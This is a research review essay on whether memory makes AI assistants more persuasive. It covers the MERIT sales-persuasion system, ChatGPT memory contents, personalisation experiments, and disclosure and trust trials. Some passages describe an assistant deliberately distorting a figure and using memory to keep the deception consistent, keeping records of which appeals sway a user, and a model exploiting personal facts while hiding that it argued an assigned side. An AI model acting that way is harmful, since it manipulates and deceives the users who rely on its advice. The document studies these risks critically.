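Giving an agent a user's plain preferences directly works about as well as having it remember them. Mehri and colleagues gave one agent the users' preferences in writing, expecting this to set an upper limit on performance. The agent that learned them over 20 sessions solved about as many problems, though users had to correct it more often. In a study with 19 real people, participants found that restating a preference in the session worked better than relying on the agent's memory.

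Memory's distinctive contribution is probably that it records things few users would write down, such as which arguments nearly persuaded them.

### What is left for memory

By the last Friday, the four arrangements give the assistant different options:

| What the assistant could do | Fresh session | One long chat | Pasted notes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the salary appeal that failed | If she mentions it again | Yes | If she noted it | If the failure was saved, or retrieval finds the chat |
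| Resume an unfinished argument | No | Yes | Rarely | If the argument was saved, or retrieval finds the chat |
| Hold her to her remark about four days | If she repeats it | Yes, word for word | If she kept the line | Yes, perhaps in new words |
| Stay consistent with its earlier advice | Only by giving the same answer afresh | Yes | Rarely | If the advice was saved, or retrieval finds the chat |
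| Save a point for a better day | No | Yes | No | Yes, and it can use signs from other chats |

A toy calculation shows why a record of failures might matter. Say there are five possible appeals (salary, growth, colleagues, hours and fear of regret), only one of them would persuade her, and each session has room for one. An assistant with a record tries each appeal once and is certain to find the right one by the fifth contact. A stateless assistant that chooses at random each time finds it with probability

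1 − (4/5)⁵ ≈ 67%

and one that always leads with the same appeal has a 20% chance. Memory's advantage disappears if she opens every chat by listing what hasn't convinced her, and it grows if hearing about the salary again makes her angry.

Unfinished arguments are a milder case. If she had to leave in the second week just as the assistant raised a possible freeze on council promotions, memory would let the assistant continue from there, while a stateless model would have to start again and might not reach the same point.

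Recalling commitments is more of a concern. On Friday the assistant can remind her that she said she would accept at four days. The reminder is relevant, but it also pressures her when she has doubts, because people dislike going back on their word. The saved version may also be firmer than what she said. She may have written "I'd probably take it", and the assistant may have saved this as "will accept if offered four days".

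Consistency helps both honest and dishonest advisers, but dishonest ones need it more. An honest adviser who forgets last week's answer about the council pension can work it out again from the facts. A model that deliberately distorted the pension's value last week needs a record of the figure it gave, or the accountant may notice that the figure has changed.

Memory also gives an assistant some choice about when to raise a point. It could wait to bring up the father's care until she mentions a miserable week at the council. If she starts every session, it can only choose which of her visits to use, though the proactive features described earlier make this less of a limit. All of this depends on the history of the exchange and is separate from tailoring an argument to her age, job or personality.

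### Why memory cannot lower the maximum

Whatever these abilities are worth, adding memory cannot reduce the most influence that a model could have. Call a rule for choosing replies a policy. A stateless policy σ depends only on what the user supplies now, U. A policy π with memory depends on U and on the store M. For any stateless policy, there is a policy with memory that copies it by ignoring the store:

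π(U, M) = σ(U) for every M

The user receives the same replies from both, so both influence her equally. If I is the total influence over all the contacts, then

max I(π) ≥ max I(σ)

where the left side covers every policy with memory and the right side every stateless one. This assumes that the user herself behaves the same way in both cases. If a notice saying that memory is on made the accountant more guarded, identical replies could have less effect on her.

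The inequality applies to the best available policy, but actual assistants may do worse with memory than without it. A note about the father, for example, might make an assistant argue for staying. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six models with a stored memory about a houseplant and found no detectable change in any of five measures of which news sources they cited. So current models can ignore an irrelevant memory, at least in that task. But memories with relevant content, such as a preference for particular outlets, shifted citations by about 35 points in some comparisons.

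If an assistant is less persuasive with memory on, the result shows how that assistant uses its memory, not how persuasive a model could be if it were trying to persuade with the same store. Memory raises that maximum only if the store contains something that the user would not have typed in the current conversation and that changes which reply works best. How often that happens is an empirical question.

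### The feedback-loop hypothesis

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, propose a reason to expect memory to increase an assistant's influence. A social media feed observes what someone clicks, infers what they like, changes what it shows them and observes again. An assistant can do the same with more detailed information, because people tell it what they fear and why they rejected its last suggestion. It can also write a new reply to suit the person, while a feed mainly chooses among existing posts.

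Li and colleagues call the closer link between observing and adapting "feedback-loop tightening". Memory extends the loop across sessions, and using the same assistant for work, money and relationships extends it across subjects. The argument does not depend on the model learning new weights from each user. They present the idea as a hypothesis about what the design makes possible and do not claim to have measured an effect.

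The loop already runs within each of the accountant's five chats, where she objects and the assistant's next reply answers her objection. With memory, each chat can continue from where the last one ended instead of starting over. This could also help her, since the assistant might save her request to stop pushing.

### MERIT

In *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind for selling car insurance. They created 60 simulated customers, each with a buying style (such as sceptical or budget-conscious), a dominant personality trait and an income bracket. From 2015 to 2025, each customer has at least one conversation a year about renewing a policy, and may have an accident, lose a job or have a child between conversations. This produced 643 dialogues of about 31 messages each. Language models wrote most of the text, and human annotators wrote some of the customers' lines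 and reviewed every session.

MERIT keeps four types of memory for each customer. Session memory summarises each conversation and records whether the sale succeeded. Concession memory logs the haggling: the opening price, the discounts requested and offered, and the result. A third type tracks the customer's state of mind, including readiness to decide. It updates its estimate of trust, x, by blending the old value with the latest signal, s:

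xₜ = γxₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)sₜ

With γ close to 1, one bad exchange lowers the estimate only slightly.

The fourth type is a running score for each persuasion strategy, such as appealing to logic, to emotion or to the insurer's credibility. After each turn the system updates the weight w of the strategy it has just used:

w ← w + αΔ

Here α sets the speed of learning, and Δ increases with a language model's recent estimates of how ready the customer is to decide. If customers become more receptive when the agent talks about their family's safety, the emotional strategy gains weight.

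The system also keeps a library of worked examples. For each turn in the earliest 80% of a customer's conversations, the sales model writes three candidate replies. GPT-5 scores them for persuasiveness and explains why the best one works, and the system saves that reply with the explanation. In later conversations, the system adds the retrieved memories and the eight most relevant examples to the prompt, without ever retraining the model.

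Kirti and colleagues compared MERIT with the same models without memory and with ten other ways of using past text or experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the persuasive appeal of the replies from 1 to 5. These are some of the results:

| System | Qwen 2.5 3B | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3.25 | 3.52 |
| Retrieval of past sessions | 3.79 | 3.82 |
| MemoryBank | 3.66 | 2.68 |
| ConditionMem | 2.45 | 4.32 |
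| Recursive summaries | 2.93 | 4.68 |
| MERIT | 4.10 | 4.74 |

MERIT scored highest on both models. But on GLM-5.1, the much stronger model, plain recursive summaries achieved about 95% of MERIT's gain over no memory, and MERIT's specialised record scored just 0.06 points higher. Memory helps only if the model can use it. On Qwen, a small model with three billion parameters, the same summaries and five other alternatives to MERIT scored lower than no memory.

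The scores in this experiment came from an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, not from purchases by real customers. The same model had also generated the customers' replies for the dataset, and the library consisted of replies that GPT-5 had rated as persuasive. A high score may partly mean that replies rated highly by one AI model are also rated highly by another.

Human annotators judged that MERIT did more than recursive summaries to advance the sale in 51 of 75 dialogues, and less in 15. But the comparison used Qwen, where the summaries did badly, and the annotators were rating a sales pitch rather than deciding whether to pay for insurance. Li and colleagues point out that simulated trust does not show that real people would trust the system.

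When Kirti and colleagues removed any single component of MERIT on Qwen, the score fell to between 2.24 and 2.57, far below that of the model with no memory. They conclude that the components depend strongly on each other. But it is hard to believe that losing the haggling log would do so much damage, since retrieving past sessions without any of MERIT's other components scored 3.79. A fault in how the reduced versions ran could produce the same pattern.

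Persuasion also did not clearly build up over time. The share of simulated customers who accepted stayed between 70.4% and 83.3% from 2015 to 2025, although changing life events make this a rough test. MERIT shows that a developer can build a strategy record from ordinary text and an unmodified model, but it is weak evidence that such a record would persuade people.

### Whether consumer memory could hold a strategy record

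OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe memory for facts, projects and preferences, and none of them describes a record of which arguments persuaded a user. Notes can contain any text, though, so the format would allow a short one such as "Came round once we discussed her father."

Some research systems built to be helpful already keep notes on how to handle a user. Mehri and colleagues compared their notes with Mem0, which mostly stores facts. With Llama-3.3-70B, users solved 41.8% of problems without memory, 43.3% with Mem0 and 46.4% with notes on how the user likes to work. One such note recorded a preference for "a narrative and engaging style". Notes like this could also be used to persuade, since recording that someone likes reasons with numbers is not much different from recording that numbers persuade her.

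A record of strategies also needs to include their outcomes. Memory may save what the accountant said about her father and omit that the assistant tried the salary argument and failed. But a product that can search old chats doesn't need a separate note, because a capable model could read the five transcripts and identify which appeals failed. The GLM-5.1 result supports this, since ordinary summaries gave the stronger model nearly all the benefit of MERIT's purpose-built scores.

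None of these studies tests whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini forms, without instructions, a record of what sways a user, or uses one to change someone's mind. A developer could search saved notes for such remarks, but would miss cases where the model infers what sways a user from old chats each time it needs to.

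## Whether knowing the user makes an assistant more persuasive

An assistant can use information about someone to persuade them even if it keeps no record of which arguments have worked. If a note records that the accountant's father needs care, a capable model can guess that hours will matter more to her than salary.

The worry about memory assumes that memory stores hold facts that would help someone influence the user, and that a model with those facts persuades people better than the same model without them. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good. Experiments on the second have had mixed results, and the largest found a very small effect.

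### What memory stores contain

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what ChatGPT had remembered, using data donated by eighty regular users. The users had obtained copies of their data through a right under European data protection law.

ChatGPT saved these memories by calling an internal tool named "bio", and the files include a log of the calls. Dash and colleagues searched for the confirmation the tool returned after each update, then traced back to the saved text and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries for 65 of the 80 users.

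They then searched each of those messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". Only 4% of the entries followed a message with such a word, so ChatGPT apparently saved the other 96% without a request. A word search can miss requests in unusual wording, but it would have to miss hundreds to change the result much.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data, as European law defines it. About 7% were classified as containing data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are rough, since GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' only 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

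GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, and here it agreed with the researchers much more often (93%). Of these entries, 73% recorded a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, such as wanting to get better at Spanish. But some entries would be very useful to someone who wanted to influence the user. One recorded that the user feared failure, particularly in major career decisions. Another recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because money was short and doctors were hard to reach.

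On average, 84% of the words in a memory saved by ChatGPT also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. Dash and colleagues describe this as 84% of the memories being directly grounded in what users said, but a memory can share most of its words with a conversation and still get the meaning wrong. In a second test, which is a better guide, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but isn't what the user said. Some of the low ratings may be too low, because GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded.

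Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 7,051 entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found a request before fewer than 5% of the entries, even though they searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings.

Their main subject was health, and they report that 41% of the entries disclosed health information. That figure is probably too high. Llama 3.3, the model that labelled the entries, put 62% of these disclosures in a category for age, gender and occupation. It also gave 82% of all the entries its lowest risk score, which it was instructed to use only for text with no personal health data. Those scores imply that at most 18% of the entries contained any, which is inconsistent with the 41% figure. Entries about stigmatised conditions such as addiction or HIV made up about 2%.

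Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory disproportionately keeps the riskiest disclosures, but their numbers don't support this. About 3.6% of both conversations and memory entries received a high risk score, and symptoms made up 4% of the health disclosures in memory, compared with 16% in conversations. They are more convincing about what happens to a fact once ChatGPT saves it. Someone who asks about a cough may end up with a note that she "experiences a persistent dry cough", which will still say so long after she has recovered.

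Both studies cover the older list of saved notes. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, four months before OpenAI launched the system that relies on background synthesis. The newer system can draw on far more of a user's chats, so it may well hold more information that a persuader could use. Outsiders will struggle to check this because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the files that users can now export no longer include memory entries.

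The first premise therefore holds, at least for ChatGPT. Most entries are mundane, but a persuader may need only one or two good ones.

### The largest test of personalised persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the second premise in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as part of a much larger study. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults took part in three experiments with 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked for about nine minutes on average with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

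The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the person's starting score and written explanation into the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further items, including age, gender, education, party and trust in AI.
- They had a second model use all of this information to pick the most promising of 12 or 20 draft replies.

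Across all three methods, personalisation made the models more persuasive by 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The average condition changed people's views by 9.4 points, so the gain from personalisation was roughly a twentieth of that.

Other changes did much more:

| Change to the AI | Gain in percentage points |
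|---|---|
| Information about the user | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (estimate) | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Picking the most promising draft replies, for open-source models | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

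The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. This also reduced their accuracy. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have helped persuade people, because telling a model to make facts up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

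Some of the change lasted. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

Telling the model to draw out the person's views before arguing made it less persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. So did telling it to appeal to the person's core moral values. These two instructions were among the least effective, though both might have been expected to benefit from knowing the listener.

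The comparison is also a fairly good match for memory, which gives a model facts about the user at the start of a new session. A model that starts without personal information can still pick some up during the conversation. In an example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, someone mentions being a "lab tech", and the AI adapts its argument to a scientific way of thinking. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of having facts in advance, beyond what people revealed as they talked.

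The most advanced models in the study were GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, all from early 2025. Newer models may be better at using what they know about a person, but they may also be better at finding strong arguments for everyone, in which case personalisation would still add little.

### Debates, donations and stock picks

Salvi and colleagues found a much larger effect in debates. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic facts about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people agreed with it more after the debate were 81.7% higher than with a human opponent. Without the facts, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

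Readers who mistake odds for probabilities will overestimate the effect. If a human debater had a 30% chance of success, a debater with odds 81.7% higher would have a chance of about 44%.

Both figures also compare GPT-4 with humans. Whether an AI argues better than people do, as one did in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, is a different question from whether personal facts help it. For that, the right comparison is between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them:

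1.817 / 1.213 ≈ 1.50

The facts raised GPT-4's odds of persuading its opponent by about 50%. That would be a substantial effect, but each condition had only about 150 debates, so the true value could be much smaller or larger. Human debaters given the same kind of facts were no more persuasive, and if anything their opponents moved further from the debaters' position.

Later papers sometimes miss this distinction. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites Salvi and colleagues for an 81.2% increase in the odds "compared to a persuader operating without personalization data", and claims a consensus that personalisation is decisive. The almost identical figure in the 2024 preprint compares GPT-4 with humans. There is no consensus either. Akbulut and colleagues, reviewing the field for their experiments on harmful manipulation, call the findings on personalisation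 conflicting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly tested personalisation.

Studies of single messages also disagree. According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Matz and colleagues found in four studies that messages ChatGPT wrote to fit people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than generic ones, while Bai and colleagues found only modest gains over a good generic message about politics. Some of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Matz and colleagues relied partly on how persuasive people thought a message was. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites charity experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing how much they gave.

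*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations in two studies. Appeals that matched the reader's demographic group raised more money than generic appeals in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong group did worse than generic ones in both. An assistant that relies on a mistaken note about the user, such as an interest inferred from a gift for someone else, may therefore be less persuasive than an assistant with no notes.

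*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a set of political experiments. In the first three, every participant talked to a chatbot that adapted to their stated preferences, and an analysis after the fact identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group that received no personalised answers, and the advantage disappeared. Persuasive conversations may often contain personal details that aren't what persuaded people, so researchers can easily mistake personalisation for the cause.

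The strongest recent evidence for an effect comes from a study of investment advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any ranking would be defensible. Participants then discussed their rankings with GPT-5.4, which argued for its own ranking. After the discussion, they ranked the companies again.

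For half the participants, GPT-5.4 had a profile from a questionnaire, with their age, job, income, household, location and values, and had to tie every reply to some fact about the person's life. For the other half, it had no profile. The researchers kept the rest as similar as they could. In both cases, the model followed the same six steps of argument and could use only the figures and arguments about the companies that participants could already see.

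With the profile, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it. They also moved closer to the AI's ranking, by an average of 1.48 points with the profile and 0.98 without it, on a scale where 4 was the largest possible disagreement. People noticed the personalisation and said the AI had influenced them more, but did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. Matching the AI's tone to their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings.

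The profile made almost no difference on a second measure in the same experiment. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. These ratings shifted towards the AI's favourite and away from its last choice by 27.6 points with the profile and 27.4 without it. If personal facts had made the AI's case much more convincing, the ratings should have shifted more with the profile. Perhaps the facts mattered only when people had to rank near-equal options. The result deserves to be taken seriously because the researchers registered their plan in advance and isolated the effect well, but it comes from one experiment with 120 people in each group.

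### Stating a fact and exploiting it

These studies do not distinguish between two ways an assistant can use what it knows about someone. It can mention a personal fact because the fact is relevant to the question, or it can exploit the fact because mentioning it is likely to sway the person.

Suppose a woman asks whether to put her savings into an account that pays good interest but locks the money up until December. The assistant replies, "You mentioned that your rental deposit is due in August, so you would need this money before you could withdraw it." The assistant is stating a fact that changes which choice is better for her. If the deposit were due in January, the assistant should give different advice.

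The stock experiment is an example of exploiting facts, because the participant's values shaped the sales pitch but had no effect on the recommendation. The researchers assigned GPT-5.4 one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of the participant. They told it to present the ranking as its own judgement and connect it to the person's life, with lines such as "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". A participant who valued stability would have heard this kind of appeal whichever company the AI had to put first.

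One way to tell the difference is to change the fact and see what else changes. If the advice changes, the fact was probably a reason for it. If only the pitch changes, the assistant may be exploiting the fact. This test can go wrong, because a good teacher also picks familiar examples without changing the lesson. A nurse may understand compound interest better through a comparison with bacterial growth, without being manipulated. The stock case is worse because the AI had a side to argue and hid this from the participants, who learned of it only afterwards.

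A tester can run this check on a model by swapping one note in the memory store and asking the same question again.

The difference between having a personal fact and using it may also explain part of the disagreement between the experiments. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added the personal information to the prompt, while Rahman and colleagues instructed the model to use a personal fact in every reply. A model that has a good general argument may do well to ignore the person's age. Consumer memory is closer to the first case, since the product gives the model notes that it can use or ignore. A model with a reason to push someone could behave more like GPT-5.4 in the stock experiment, even if no one told it to.

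### The case for scepticism and the reply

Sceptics say that personalisation adds little beyond good arguments. Their best evidence is the large study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and its finding has a plausible explanation. If people change their minds mainly because they hear facts they had not considered, a fact that persuades one person will often persuade others too, so knowing the user makes the model only slightly more persuasive.

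The usual reply is that most of these tests used a few demographic facts, whereas a memory store can contain private details a user has shared over months. *Personalized to Persuade* cites a similar argument, that personalisation must draw on richer characteristics, such as personality or moral values, to be effective.

I find this reply only half convincing, because the evidence does not divide neatly between thin and rich information.

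Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each person's own explanation of their view, which is more useful in an argument than age or gender, but found almost no gain in persuasion. Rahman and colleagues found a larger effect using questionnaire answers about age, job, income and values.

The subject of the conversation may matter more than how much the assistant knows about the user. The accountant's father is irrelevant to a question of national policy, and an argument about housing or taxes will persuade her about as well as it persuades her neighbour. But his care is one of her main considerations when she is deciding whether to take a job. Memory stores contain many goals, plans and worries, which bear on personal decisions far more than on political ones. Most of the large experiments have been about politics, so researchers may have looked for the effect where it is smallest.

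Sceptics can answer that people asking for advice on a personal decision usually mention the important facts themselves, though someone may mention her father but not her fear of failure.

### An experiment that would decide it

To settle the dispute, researchers would need people who have used an assistant for at least several months and who agree to let a model read their real memory store. Each person would face a personal decision between defensible options, preferably with a little real money at stake. The same model would argue for an option that the researchers had picked at random, and it would have one of four things in its prompt:

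- nothing about the person
- a short demographic profile
- the person's own memory store
- a stranger's memory store of similar length

All four groups would need the same instructions and the same pool of facts about the options. The difference between the first and third groups is the memory increment for that decision. Comparing the second with the third shows whether what users told the assistant over months adds anything to a few demographic facts. The stranger's memory store helps separate the effect of accurate knowledge from that of a longer prompt, although wrong details could also put people off. The researchers should record what people chose as well as what they said they believed, and check again a month later.

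None of the experiments described here did all of this, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice comes closest, because it compared real conversation history with a survey profile. But the chatbot had at most four short sessions to draw on, all on assigned topics, and it was not trying to persuade anyone. The researchers also told it not to speculate about people beyond what they had said, which ruled out inferences that might make a long history valuable.

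That trial included one test of whether people went along with the AI. At the end, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household item, and participants chose which suggestions to accept, believing that part of their bonus depended on picking plausible ones. People whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than those whose chatbot had none, but no more of the impossible ones. The survey profile made no detectable difference to either. This hints that memory might make people a little more receptive without making them gullible. However, this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for their number.

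The size of the deciding experiment depends on how small an effect it has to detect. For two groups of equal size, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number of people needed in each group is about

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the spread of people's answers, measured as a standard deviation, and δ is the difference to be detected. If σ is 20 points on a 100-point scale, which is an assumption, an effect of 3 points needs about 700 people per group. An effect of 0.43 points needs about 34,000. So a trial of ordinary size could show that real memory makes a model much more persuasive, but if it found nothing, a small effect could still exist.

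Outside researchers will find it difficult to recruit even 700 long-term users willing to share their saved chat memories, especially if ChatGPT's export files no longer include them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already hold their users' saved memories and could ask for volunteers.

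## Whether being remembered makes users disclose, trust and return more

Memory could also strengthen an assistant's influence even when the stored facts don't help it persuade the user. People often take advice from someone because they feel close to them. If memory makes users feel known, they may give the assistant's suggestions more weight, even on subjects unrelated to what it has stored.

Suppose the nurse from the earlier example tells her assistant that she froze during an emergency on the ward. A week later she opens a new session to ask about shift patterns, and the assistant asks how work has been since the emergency. She feels known, so she tells it about an argument with her supervisor that she hasn't mentioned to anyone else. The conversation helps, and she comes to trust the assistant more and use it more often. Each visit adds to what the assistant remembers and gives it another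 chance to influence her.

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Altman and Taylor set out in 1973, holds that relationships between people deepen as they gradually disclose more to each other. Each step from memory to influence still needs its own evidence. If feeling remembered makes people disclose slightly more, and disclosing more makes them trust slightly more, memory's effect on trust through disclosure will be very small.

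### From feeling remembered to disclosing more

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students talked to a voice agent called InteLLA in ten daily sessions of about five minutes each. InteLLA retrieved fragments of past conversations as it talked, and it opened each session after the first by mentioning something the student had said before.

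After every session, students rated ten statements from 1 to 7. The researchers combined these into five scores: familiarity, comfort with self-disclosure, perceived memory, conversational quality and enjoyment. They then tested whether each score predicted the others in the next session. For memory and disclosure, the model was

Dₜ₊₁ = a + βMₜ + ρDₜ + γt + error

where M is perceived memory, D is comfort with disclosure, t is the session number, and a is a separate constant for each student. The constant removes lasting differences between students, such as some being more open than others throughout. The term ρDₜ allows for how comfortable the student already felt.

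When students felt better remembered than usual, they tended to feel more comfortable disclosing things the next day, by about a sixth of a unit for each unit of perceived memory (β = 0.165, p = 0.001).

Perceived memory had almost no direct link with enjoyment in the next session (0.005). It had an indirect one, because students who were more comfortable disclosing also enjoyed the session more, with a coefficient of 0.497. Multiplying the two steps gives

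0.165 × 0.497 ≈ 0.082

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.029 to 0.155. Sumida and colleagues conclude that memory contributes to later enjoyment mainly by supporting deeper disclosure.

The interviews fit this account. One student called InteLLA's recall of earlier sessions a "springboard" for further conversation. Another stopped trying to build a relationship with InteLLA after it forgot the name of their cat, and began treating the sessions as speaking practice.

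All the students used a version with memory, so the study cannot show that memory caused them to open up. Enjoyment is another possible cause. It predicted comfort with disclosure in the next session more strongly than perceived memory did (0.280), and the researchers tested each predictor separately. A pleasant session could make a student feel well remembered at the time and more open in the next session, even if memory contributed nothing.

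The measures add to the uncertainty. One of the two statements used to score perceived memory was "I feel that this conversational AI understands me", which a student could agree with after a single good conversation. The disclosure score recorded how comfortable students felt discussing personal matters, not what they revealed. Students rated disclosure and enjoyment on the same questionnaire, so the second step in the indirect path could run in either direction.

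The results also give little support to the idea of a spiral, in which memory and disclosure keep increasing each other. Comfort with disclosure did predict perceived memory in the next session, with a coefficient of 0.268. But a one-unit rise in perceived memory would then come back, two sessions later, as a rise of only

0.165 × 0.268 ≈ 0.04

units through disclosure. Over the ten sessions, comfort with disclosure rose by about 0.7 points, while perceived memory did not rise at all, even though InteLLA had more to remember each day.

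In a second study, *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 adults an emotional support companion called PAIR to use in everyday life for 14 days. The participants completed 1,093 sessions. Each evening PAIR wrote a summary of up to 150 words, covering recurring worries, the user's corrections and how its earlier suggestions had turned out. PAIR used this summary in later sessions.

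Users wrote less as the days went by, even though they might be expected to write more if being remembered makes people disclose more. Their opening accounts became 3.4% shorter each day, and their messages 4.3% shorter. At those rates, the opening accounts would be about 36% shorter on the last day than on the first, and the messages about 44% shorter. But the average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second.

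Users can write shorter messages without disclosing less, because a companion that remembers their background needs less explanation. One participant kept his opening messages short on purpose and waited for PAIR to ask questions. But another shared less over time because the advice had become repetitive.

Feeling understood did not depend much on a long history either. Ratings of how well PAIR understood people averaged 5.45 out of 7 and did not reliably increase over the two weeks. One participant felt understood "right from day one". People mostly said they felt understood because PAIR asked follow-up questions and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice, both of which a stateless model can do.

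Recall still mattered to some of them. One was surprised when PAIR brought up a small thing they had mentioned once, a week or two earlier. But 12 of the 19 said PAIR forgot things, and nine said that their corrections didn't last or that they had given up making them. As with the cat's name, users who expect an assistant to remember may be more disappointed when it forgets than users who don't. Quan and colleagues had no group without memory, so they can't say whether PAIR's memory helped the relationship overall.

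They also cite earlier research with more mixed results. In a study of CareCall, a chatbot for public health check-ins, long-term memory helped the chatbot feel familiar and helped users disclose more about their health. In a twelve-week study of social chatbots, people discussed a narrower range of subjects over time, and only some people went into more depth.

### Trust, dependence and return

The largest trial on the later steps, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked adults in the United States to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

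One of the main outcomes was emotional dependence, which the researchers measured with statements such as "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month more dependent on it, and so did people who trusted it more. Trust and repeated contact may build attachment, but people who were becoming dependent may also have used and trusted ChatGPT more as a result. The researchers can't rule this out because they did not assign people to trust ChatGPT or to use it heavily, and they measured trust only at the end.

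In the randomised part of the trial, people assigned to personal topics were on average slightly less dependent at the end than people who could talk about anything, after allowing for time spent. But people assigned to text disclosed more than people assigned to voice and also became more dependent. Perhaps the personal topics did not increase dependence because answering a set question about gratitude, for example, is not much like confiding in someone.

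The trial cannot show what effect memory had, because the researchers did not vary it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion report, states that memory was on for both text and voice users.

That report also examined about 6,000 heavy users of the ordinary product. It used automated classifiers to detect emotional cues in their conversations, such as pet names and requests for support. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered some of them in more than half their conversations. Over time, the rates mostly stayed flat or fell, although they rose for a small group. Users who had written custom instructions, which are fairly similar to memory because they also carry personal information into every session, triggered the classifiers at about the same rates as users who had not.

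*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people for three weeks, and 155 finished. It compared people who had a companion chatbot with people who did not, so a difference between the groups could come from any feature of the chatbot.

Two of the trials described earlier did vary memory:

| Trial | Length | What the researchers varied | Did they vary memory? |
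|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Text or voice; topic | No, it was on for everyone |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 21 days | Companion chatbot or control | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warmth; emotional or political topics; memory | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | No memory, session summaries or a survey profile | Yes |

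The two trials that varied memory did not find that it made people like the chatbot more or feel closer to it. Their results deserve more weight on this question than the correlations in Sumida and colleagues' study, because the trials randomly assigned which participants used a chatbot with memory. They still don't show what happens after someone has confided in an assistant for a year, when it could remember a bereavement or the end of a marriage.

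None of this shows whether memory makes people come back, because most of these studies required them to. Fang and colleagues paid participants $100 for finishing and excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, so their study can't reveal much about why people return. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final sample. Quan and colleagues also scheduled daily check-ins and paid people partly by the number of days they completed. How often people used PAIR did not change reliably over the two weeks.

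Fang and colleagues let people talk for longer than they had to. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for people using text, so a chatbot's design can affect how long people choose to stay. To test whether memory makes people return, a trial could give half its participants a chatbot with memory, stop the payments and reminders after a month, and record who still opens the app.

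### When a companion asks the user to stay

Outside trials, users spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT, according to an estimate cited by Fang and colleagues. Companion apps usually combine memory with an invented personality, constant affection and sometimes romance, so this figure is weak evidence about the effect of memory alone.

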